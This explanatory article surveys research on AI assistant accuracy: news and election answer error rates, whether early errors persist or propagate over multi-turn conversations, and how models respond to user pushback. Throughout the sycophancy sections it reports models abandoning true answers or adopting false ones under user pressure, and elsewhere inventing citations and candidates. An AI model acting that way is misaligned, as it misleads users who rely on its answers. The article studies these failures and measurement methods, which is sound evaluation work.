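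The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a figure that counts poor sourcing (31% of answers) and missing context (14%) as well as factual errors. The closest figure to an error rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, which includes misquotations. That figure ranged from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. Many of the errors involved outdated information. For example, three assistants named Francis as the current Pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

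The assistants differed far more on sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this gap. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. Few ordinary users make such a request, so the 72%, and therefore the 45%, may overstate the problems they would see.

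The journalists also rated whether each response distinguished fact from opinion and attributed opinions correctly. They found significant problems in 6% of responses. When the Czech broadcaster asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a politician had expressed that view.

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend:

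| Significant issue, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

These figures come from 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and some definitions changed between rounds. With samples of this size, the fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance, but the fall in confusion between opinion and fact is probably real.

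The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. They also applied strict standards. The Spanish broadcaster objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source implied a lack of "preparation", though another rater might have accepted the wording. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since the EBU is calling for stricter rules on how assistants use news, and Canada's CBC is suing OpenAI. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to look at the examples as well as the percentages.

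An older study of news found a much higher error rate. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported that eight AI search tools had answered more than 60% of its queries incorrectly. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This tests whether a tool can trace a passage to its source, not whether it answers questions about the news correctly. Some of the publishers also blocked AI companies' crawlers. The result was still a fair criticism of the tools at the time, since an ordinary Google search found each article within the first three results. But the tools tested, which included Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3, are now out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest.

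### Election information

Election rules change often and differ from place to place, so an outdated answer can cause someone to lose their vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search enabled. They collected 2,400 answers in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. Three-quarters of the questions were ones voters might ask, such as whether they could vote by mail. The rest were leading questions about false or disputed claims.

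Of the 900 English answers to voter questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but incomplete, and 12% were outdated or otherwise inaccurate. The error rate is therefore 12%. ISD's summary gives 29% because it also counts the incomplete answers. To grade the responses, the researchers first wrote a full answer to every question from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in the responses, and seven analysts then classified each response by hand.

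GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Many of Claude's remaining answers only left something out, so its score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were false. With only 150 answers per model, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be due to chance, but their lead over the other four is too large for that.

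Some of the errors could have serious consequences. Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November in two answers. Five of the six models gave the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature problem as five business days after the election, but a temporary law allows only five calendar days. All six stated at least once that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot for a missing or incorrect date on the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

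A question's wording also affects whether the answer includes an important detail. In Utah, postal voters must write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 did. A test of narrow questions would therefore miss many of these omissions.

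In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because more answers were incomplete. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. The models handled false claims much better. They refuted the claim in 91% of answers to English leading questions and endorsed it in four of 300. That may be partly because journalists had already debunked many of these claims.

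The ISD team chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results are not an estimate for the whole country. The team asked each question only once, and it tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the companies add to their consumer apps.

Other election studies report error rates about three times as high. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In Britain, the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, a companion chatbot. The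 errors included an invented candidate and a made-up expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

These results are compatible with ISD's 12%, because the studies used different questions and partly different assistants. A question about a candidate's record has more ways to get it wrong than one about a registration deadline. Including Replika, which people use mainly for companionship, may also have raised the error rate in the Demos study.

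### Asking the same question every day

Most of these studies used one answer to each question, although an assistant may give a different answer a few seconds later. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is measuring this variation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark, it put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

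Full Fact scores answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Transparency covers distinguishing fact from opinion, citing good sources and admitting uncertainty, so a low transparency score doesn't by itself show that an assistant presents opinions as facts.

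The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Their most common faults resembled those in the American election study. They sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to the whole country. In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time. If each question were asked only once, such a model could look reliable or unreliable depending on the day.

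In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims that its reporters were about to fact-check. It found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models, for example, accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the trial's error rate can't be calculated. The claims were also unusually difficult because they were new and nobody had yet published a fact-check of them.

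OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them again. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then, Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles on those claims, which didn't exist when the reporters first asked.

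## Do early errors carry into later turns?

Most of the tests so far judged one answer to one question, but people also ask follow-up questions, and a wrong first answer can affect the rest of the conversation. With every new question, chat software sends the model the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers. Suppose an assistant has wrongly written that Gustave Eiffel drew the first design of his tower. When the user asks the next question, that sentence is part of the model's input, along with the user's words and any new search results, and nothing marks it as a mistake.

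The model may then treat the sentence as evidence. Models are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a text that credits Eiffel in one paragraph usually credits him in the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest this as the reason models make more mistakes after seeing their own. Models can also follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted false statements in 31-line texts, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases, although it had answered all of those questions correctly without the text. This model is very small by current standards. The examples in the prompt also asked it to answer only from the text, which explains part of the result.

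Users can also repeat an error in their next question. For example, someone who has just read that Eiffel drew the design may ask what inspired him to draw it. If the assistant saves notes for later conversations, the error can end up in those notes too.

*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two routes in 144 constructed conversations. The researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the same reply, as similar as possible apart from one fact. They then passed the incorrect version to the assistant's memory, to the program that wrote the user's next question, to both, or to neither. The error's influence generally faded over later turns, but it lasted longer when the error had entered through the memory. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, compared with 27.5% for repairing the questions and 98.3% for repairing both.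 Sometimes an error disappeared from the replies while a trace of it stayed in the memory, so an evaluator who reads only the replies may conclude too early that it is gone.

### Repeated errors, new errors and general decline

A later answer can be wrong in ways that look similar but have different causes. Suppose the user who read the false claim about Eiffel asks three more questions:

- Who deserves the credit for the tower? The assistant again names Eiffel as the designer. This is **error persistence**, the return of the same error.
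- How did the design come about? The assistant describes sketches that Eiffel never made. This is **error propagation**, a new error caused by the earlier one.
- When does the tower close? The assistant gives last winter's closing time. This error has nothing to do with the design.

The error rate can rise over a conversation even if no error causes another, either because models handle long inputs less well or because the questions get harder.

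Persistence is fairly easy to measure because an evaluator can list the errors in the first answer and count how many reappear in later ones. An error cannot reappear if the conversation changes subject, so it is best to count only conversations that return to the subject of the error. Propagation is harder to measure because the evaluator needs to know what the model would have answered without the first error.

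### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests whole conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 are modelled on past California bar exams. Half of the research questions are based on well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half on obscure ones with 5 to 30. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

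A second language model plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

To limit the cost, the team used 100 opening questions from each of these three subjects and judged five randomly chosen claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. Taking the same number from each answer also stops a model from improving its score by writing less. For coding, the team judged each of the 600 answers as a whole and failed any that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

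| Share that failed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages of 30.2% and 38.2% mix two measures, a share of claims in three subjects and a share of answers in the fourth. A failed claim isn't necessarily false, since HalluHard's judge can fail a true claim for a faulty citation. Both models date from late 2025, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant is wrong on everyday questions.

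More reasoning did not reliably lower the failure rate. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

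Search reduced false references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a false reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The content figures include nearly all claims with false references, since a nonexistent source can't support anything. Subtracting the false references from all failed claims leaves the claims whose real source didn't support them. This share barely changed with search for GPT-5.2 Thinking (47.2% before, 46.2% after) but halved for Opus 4.5, from 45.4% to 22.6%. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore had real papers to cite, but it still attributed things to them that they don't contain. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because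 many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link. GPT also cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources.

Failure rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and their evidence is that the same wrong references come back. They counted these for seven models without search on the research questions:

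| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared in later turns. The models with the most wrong references did not repeat the largest share of them. GPT-5.2, for example, made far fewer than GPT-5 but repeated a much larger share. The count can't show whether a model builds new false claims on old ones, because the new claims may cite different sources. It also doesn't cover models with search, which start with far fewer false references.

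### Harder questions can look like propagation

Fan and colleagues attribute the falling error rate in coding conversations to the questions. Users start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for made-up details. By the same reasoning, harder follow-up questions can raise the error rate in legal conversations, even if every first answer was correct.

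HalluHard's follow-up questions may well be harder than the opening ones. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. In a separate test with short questions, the models often declined to answer about made-up papers and artworks, but they tended to guess about real ones that few people have written about. A follow-up that moves from a famous case to an obscure one would therefore produce more errors.

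*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models without search on 948 questions from 238 Reddit conversations in which real patients asked doctors for advice and then followed up. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the doctors'. All five models did worse on the third question than on the first. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. This pattern can be misleading, because a drop in scores doesn't by itself show that early errors caused later ones.

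Wrong answers also tended to follow other wrong answers. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one, a ratio of 6.1. The ratio for the other models was between 1.9 and 4.2. Munnangi and Savage call the 38.6% an "error propagation rate", but it would be just as high if some patients simply had conditions that GPT-5 knows little about. The ratio also leaves out what happened after partly correct answers, which made up nearly half of GPT-5's total.

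To test whether a model's own errors caused the decline, Munnangi and Savage then replaced all of its earlier answers with the doctors' answers. If they had, its score should have recovered, but GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse, Haiku improved by 3.6 points, and the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash could have been due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores decline mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

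That is probably right, but the test can't show how much harm a particular error did, because it replaced both good and bad answers. The doctors' answers were also shorter, averaging 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5, so the replacement may have removed details that would have helped with the next question.

### Replacing only the error

A better test corrects the error and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose an evaluation has 200 two-turn conversations, and 40 of the first answers contain an error. The evaluator corrects only those errors, then has the model answer the second question again.

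| First answer | Conversations | Second answer wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Right | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Wrong, then corrected by the evaluator | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |

Second answers are wrong 25 percentage points more often after a wrong first answer than after a correct one. Correcting the first answer removes 17.5 of those points, so the error itself causes that part of the difference. The other 7.5 points remain after the correction, so they must come from something else about these 40 conversations, such as harder subjects. Comparing only the first two rows would overstate the effect of the error by more than 40%.

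The 17.5 points still combine persistence and propagation. To separate them, the evaluator has to read the wrong second answers. Suppose 5 of the original 14 repeat the first error, the other 9 contain a new one, and all 7 wrong answers after the correction contain new errors. Persistence then accounts for 5 of the 40 conversations, or 12.5 points. Answers with new errors fell from 9 to 7, so propagation accounts for the other 2 conversations, or 5 points.

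Forty conversations are too few for firm conclusions. If the correction fixed the second answer in ten conversations and made it wrong in three, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time even if corrections had no effect. Models can give a different answer on a second try, so the evaluator should rerun the uncorrected conversations as well.

After the evaluator corrects the first answer, the error may remain in the user's second question, for example if it asks what inspired Eiffel to draw the design. If the evaluator keeps that question, the test measures only the effect of the model's own earlier words. If the evaluator writes a new question to suit the corrected answer, the test also includes the user's part in passing the error on, but the two second answers then respond to different questions. Xiao and colleagues avoid this choice by varying the model's earlier answer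 and the user's question separately.

### Does it matter that the first fact was false?

Before these studies, *How language model hallucinations can snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already described how one error can lead to others. According to Sadi and colleagues' summary, models that gave a wrong answer early on supported it with further false claims, which they rejected when asked about them separately.

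Sadi and colleagues looked for the same effect within single answers, using three models without search. They took 111 answers to SimpleQA questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

The control weakens that evidence of propagation. Later errors fell just as much when the team inserted a different wrong fact instead of the right one. Of the 97 answers where the two can be compared, 45% had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the question separately, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases.

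These models had learned little about the subject, so they would probably have produced false details whatever the first fact was. Selection also explains some of the fall in later errors. The team had picked answers that contained such errors, so a fresh continuation would probably have had fewer even with the original wrong fact in place. The results don't contradict Zhang's, because Zhang's team used facts that the models had learned. A first error may do more damage on familiar subjects, where the model could otherwise have answered correctly, than on obscure ones.

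### Changing the earlier turns

Sinha and colleagues directly varied the number of errors in a conversation. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. An answer counted as right if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake wasn't counted again.

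Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any decline had to come from the length of the conversation. The largest non-thinking models, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect in this condition. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the decline caused by length but not the decline caused by earlier errors.

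Qwen3 models with thinking switched on resisted the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the history also helped the non-thinking models.

Thinking probably does not protect factual answers as well. In the running-sum task, the model can recompute each step from the list of numbers it was given. A model that has wrongly credited Eiffel with drawing the design has no comparable source to check unless it searches again, and a follow-up question often requires it to refer back to its earlier answer. HalluHard's count of repeated references shows no consistent benefit from thinking. Thinking was associated with less repetition for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but more for GPT-5, although the counts are small.

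In *LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues studied tasks that users explain bit by bit, splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving models one piece per turn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) that performance dropped by 39%, a much-quoted figure, and that Laban's team attributed the drop to models attempting an answer before they had all the information.

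Chen and colleagues then collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4o classify the cause. It attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to the model's earlier responses and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. They also found that a model's final answer usually closely resembled its previous one, whether or not the final answer was right, a tendency they call contextual inertia.

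The 70% to 90% is weaker evidence of propagation than it sounds:

- GPT-4o judged the cause by reading the conversations. Nobody changed the earlier responses to see whether the final answer improved.
- The figure includes earlier responses that were correct as far as they went but misleading once the user added more information.
- The team chose problems that the model could usually solve when it received all the information at once. This rules out most failures due to difficulty, so earlier responses were bound to account for a large share of what was left.

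Sinha and colleagues made a similar estimate for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged from written descriptions of failed attempts that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective on such tasks, which is why they built the running-sum test.

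### A controlled test with search

Search should make it easier for a model to correct an earlier error, but none of these experiments allowed it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a controlled test with search in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They first had two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, answer difficult questions from memory, and recorded a wrong answer to each question. They then asked 100 of the questions again, sometimes after inserting the wrong answer into the conversation as if the assistant had said it: "My best guess without searching is…, but I'm not sure." The model could then search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents before answering.

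| What the conversation contained | Qwen3.5: gave the recorded wrong answer | Qwen3.5: correct | Nemotron: gave the recorded wrong answer | Nemotron: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 2% | 29% | 3% | 13% |
| The wrong answer | 10% | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| The correct answer | 2% | 46% | 1% | 34% |

When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, Qwen3.5 gave that answer five times as often as it did otherwise, and Nemotron seven times as often. The increase averaged 13 percentage points across the two models, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 17.5. An earlier correct answer raised accuracy by 17 points in one model and 21 in the other, which is good evidence that the models rely on what is already in the conversation, whether it is right or wrong.

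The wrong answer did little measurable harm to accuracy. Nemotron's accuracy rose by six points, while Qwen3.5's fell by three, less than the four-point difference between two identical Qwen3.5 runs. The models would mostly have been wrong on questions this hard anyway, so the repeated error seems largely to have replaced other errors. On easier questions, it could replace more correct answers.

The effect also depends on the set-up. In a smaller run with different questions and settings, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in none of 25 attempts, though 68% of those attempts produced no readable answer. The test also measures only whether an error persists, because the model answers the same question twice. Testing whether it propagates would require a different follow-up question whose answer depends on the first.

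Calling the earlier answer a guess may make the effect look smaller than it would be in a real conversation, where assistants seldom do so. Pagadala and colleagues compared hedged and confident wordings in a larger experiment, where they supplied the documents themselves instead of using search. When the documents were irrelevant to the answer, Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong answer in 15.8% of responses after the hedged wording and 37.9% after the confident wording, "The answer is…".

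The models repeated their errors much less often when the documents contained the right answer. Even after the confident version, Qwen3.5 repeated its error in only 2.1% of responses, Gemma in 0.6% and gpt-oss in 3.0%. Nemotron still repeated its error in 27.5%, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, although it had the same documents in both conditions. For most of these models, then, an earlier error persists mainly when the model hasn't seen the evidence against it. In the runs with search, Nemotron repeated its wrong answer 21 times, and its searches hadn't found the page with the right answer in any of those cases.

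## Does a correction or a new search remove an error?

Users object to answers they think are wrong, and sometimes they are right. But they also object to true claims, and an assistant that backs down from a true claim introduces an error.

### Four cases to test separately

Suppose an assistant has written that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, which is true, and that Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself, which is false. The conversation could continue in at least four ways:

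- **The user corrects a real error.** "No, Koechlin and Nouguier designed it." The assistant should accept this and use it in later answers.
- **The user disputes a true claim.** "330 metres can't be right." The assistant should keep the claim, ideally after checking it.
- **The user introduces a false claim.** "Since the tower is 324 metres tall, how long would it take to climb?" The assistant should point out the mistake, although the user didn't ask about it.
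- **The assistant searches again, and nobody has told it that anything is wrong.** While answering a later question, it finds a page that credits the two engineers. It should say that its earlier answer was wrong.

In the last case, the assistant might name the right engineers without mentioning its earlier answer. The new answer is correct, but the user has two conflicting answers and may not notice. An evaluator should therefore record whether the assistant corrected itself openly, silently or not at all.

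The wording of an objection also affects how often models change their answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?", but 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. A single score for pushback would therefore depend on how many objections of each kind the evaluator included.

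### Why the score needs two sides

Take 100 conversations in which 20 first answers are wrong and 80 are right. The user supplies the right answer in the 20 and disputes the answer in the 80. A model that always gives way produces this table:

| | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, user corrects it | 20 | 0 |
| First answer right, user disputes it | 80 | 0 |

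A model that always changes its answer accepts 100% of valid corrections but keeps 0% of its true claims, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. A model that never changes its answer accepts 0% of valid corrections and keeps 100% of its true claims, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Averaging the two rates gives both models 50%, the same as a model that changes its answer at random half the time, so an evaluator should publish both rates.

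Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for whether pushback helps overall. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after pushback, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy then changes by:

(1 − a) × c − a × k

The first part is the gain from correcting wrong answers, and the second is the loss from abandoning right ones. Pushback therefore raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*).

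Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, answering every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) before settling on an answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Counting only abandoned answers would have made the model look worse with longer replies.

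*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports much more harm from pushback. The two models tested, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, abandoned 42% to 43% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback would help these models only if fewer than a quarter of their first answers were right.

The trade-off also appears in much stronger models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own. When the user suggested the answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. Measuring only user suggestions would make Opus 5 look far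 more reliable, but would miss how much less often it adopts answers from trustworthy sources.

Neither model separated correct suggestions from wrong ones well. Half of the suggested answers were correct, so even if Opus 5 adopted only correct ones, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from trustworthy sources. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every correct suggestion, it must also have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

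Making models less compliant can also make them more likely to reject correct information. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models to resist users' unsupported claims, the models also became less willing to follow trustworthy sources. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. A developer who reported only how often these models kept true claims could present them as improved.

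### How models respond to disagreement

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), an early study of longer arguments, challenged three small models up to seven times in a row and found that they changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. On hard multiple-choice questions, the rate at which Claude Haiku changed its answer reached 50% by the fourth turn when its first answer was wrong, but stayed at about 10% when its first answer was right.

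These figures count any change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. A model that abandoned 10% of its remaining right answers at every turn, and never returned to them, would have only 48% of them left after seven turns. With one type of challenge, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% after one follow-up to 5% after seven. These models date from 2024 and had no search, so the rates are now only of historical interest.

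In a more recent study, Alnasser and colleagues asked each of 14 models 210 questions and then challenged the answers with sentences such as "That's completely false", which produced 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while the much smaller DeepSeek 7B did so in about 40%.

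Keeping a claim is good only if the claim is true. For the 70 questions about facts, two judge models rated 95.5% and 96.6% of the first answers correct, so Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of these exchanges began with a correct answer, leaving only about 40 wrong answers among 980. The study therefore provides useful evidence on whether models keep true claims, but little evidence on whether they accept valid corrections.

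A model that starts at 96% accuracy also has little to gain from pushback. By Lee's formula, a model that corrected all its errors would still lose accuracy overall if it abandoned more than about 4% of its right answers. This assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. Real users probably challenge wrong answers more often, so changing answers when challenged would hurt accuracy less.

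The 96% applies only to the factual questions in the study, because the explanations and advice have no single correct answer to compare with. The 65% covers all three kinds of question, so it isn't the rate at which models kept true claims. The effect of a challenge also depended on the kind of question. Calling an answer baseless or asking for its sources raised the share of claims that models kept, by 9.4 percentage points for advice, 4.8 for facts and 2.8 for explanations. Telling a model that it wasn't qualified to advise lowered the share by 6.7 points.

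An apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. About a third of the replies contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Searching a reply for the right answer's wording is also unreliable, since a model may mention that answer only to reject it. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of grading underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often models gave in. The judge needs to identify the claim in the final reply and check it.

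Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested several kinds of objection on the same answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions without search and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in different ways:

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without giving another | 12 | 71 |
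| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user stated, right or wrong. When the user objected without offering an alternative, the model lost six times as many right answers as it gained. It also lost ten right answers after the user stated the right one, but these are probably mostly grading errors, which Tran found to be the usual cause with a similar wording. The last row shows that the model was almost as easy to mislead as to correct. A test that included only valid corrections would miss this and make the model appear to learn readily from its mistakes.

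### When the user brings the mistake

Users sometimes include a false statement in a request without asking whether it is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on such requests, for example from a student who wanted search terms on the subject for an exam. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. They pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. In 29.4% of replies, they mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

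The researchers then tested whether readers noticed the pushback by asking 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement false reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, such as a reply that called the statement an oversimplification, both figures were about 29%.

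Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, fell significantly only after replies that began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly. With four kinds of reply and three languages, each group had only about 25 people, so this could be chance. The participants were also looking for search terms in long replies about difficult subjects, and the pushback took up only two or three of about 47 lines. People who ask directly whether a claim is true would probably notice a correction more often.

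A judge model reads the whole reply and may count a correction that most people would miss. Evaluators can only learn whether users come away with the right belief by asking them. An easier check is to record whether the reply states the correction explicitly and near the beginning.

Models may be easiest to mislead when they are already unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) used questions based on online searches and added a user's false belief. With reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the error the user suggested. Testing false beliefs only on questions the model answers correctly would miss these cases.

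### A fresh search, a new conversation or a retraction?

Nobody appears to have compared these three remedies on the same errors in a search-grounded assistant. The available experiments, mostly on small open models without live search, suggest that the best remedy depends on where the error came from.

If an error comes from the model's training, the model will probably make it again in a new conversation. Tran tested several remedies on the 81 wrong answers, all of which were still wrong when the question was asked a second time. Repeating the question up to three more times corrected two. Starting a new conversation corrected none. Allowing the model to abstain also corrected none, although the model then declined to answer in 94% of cases. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

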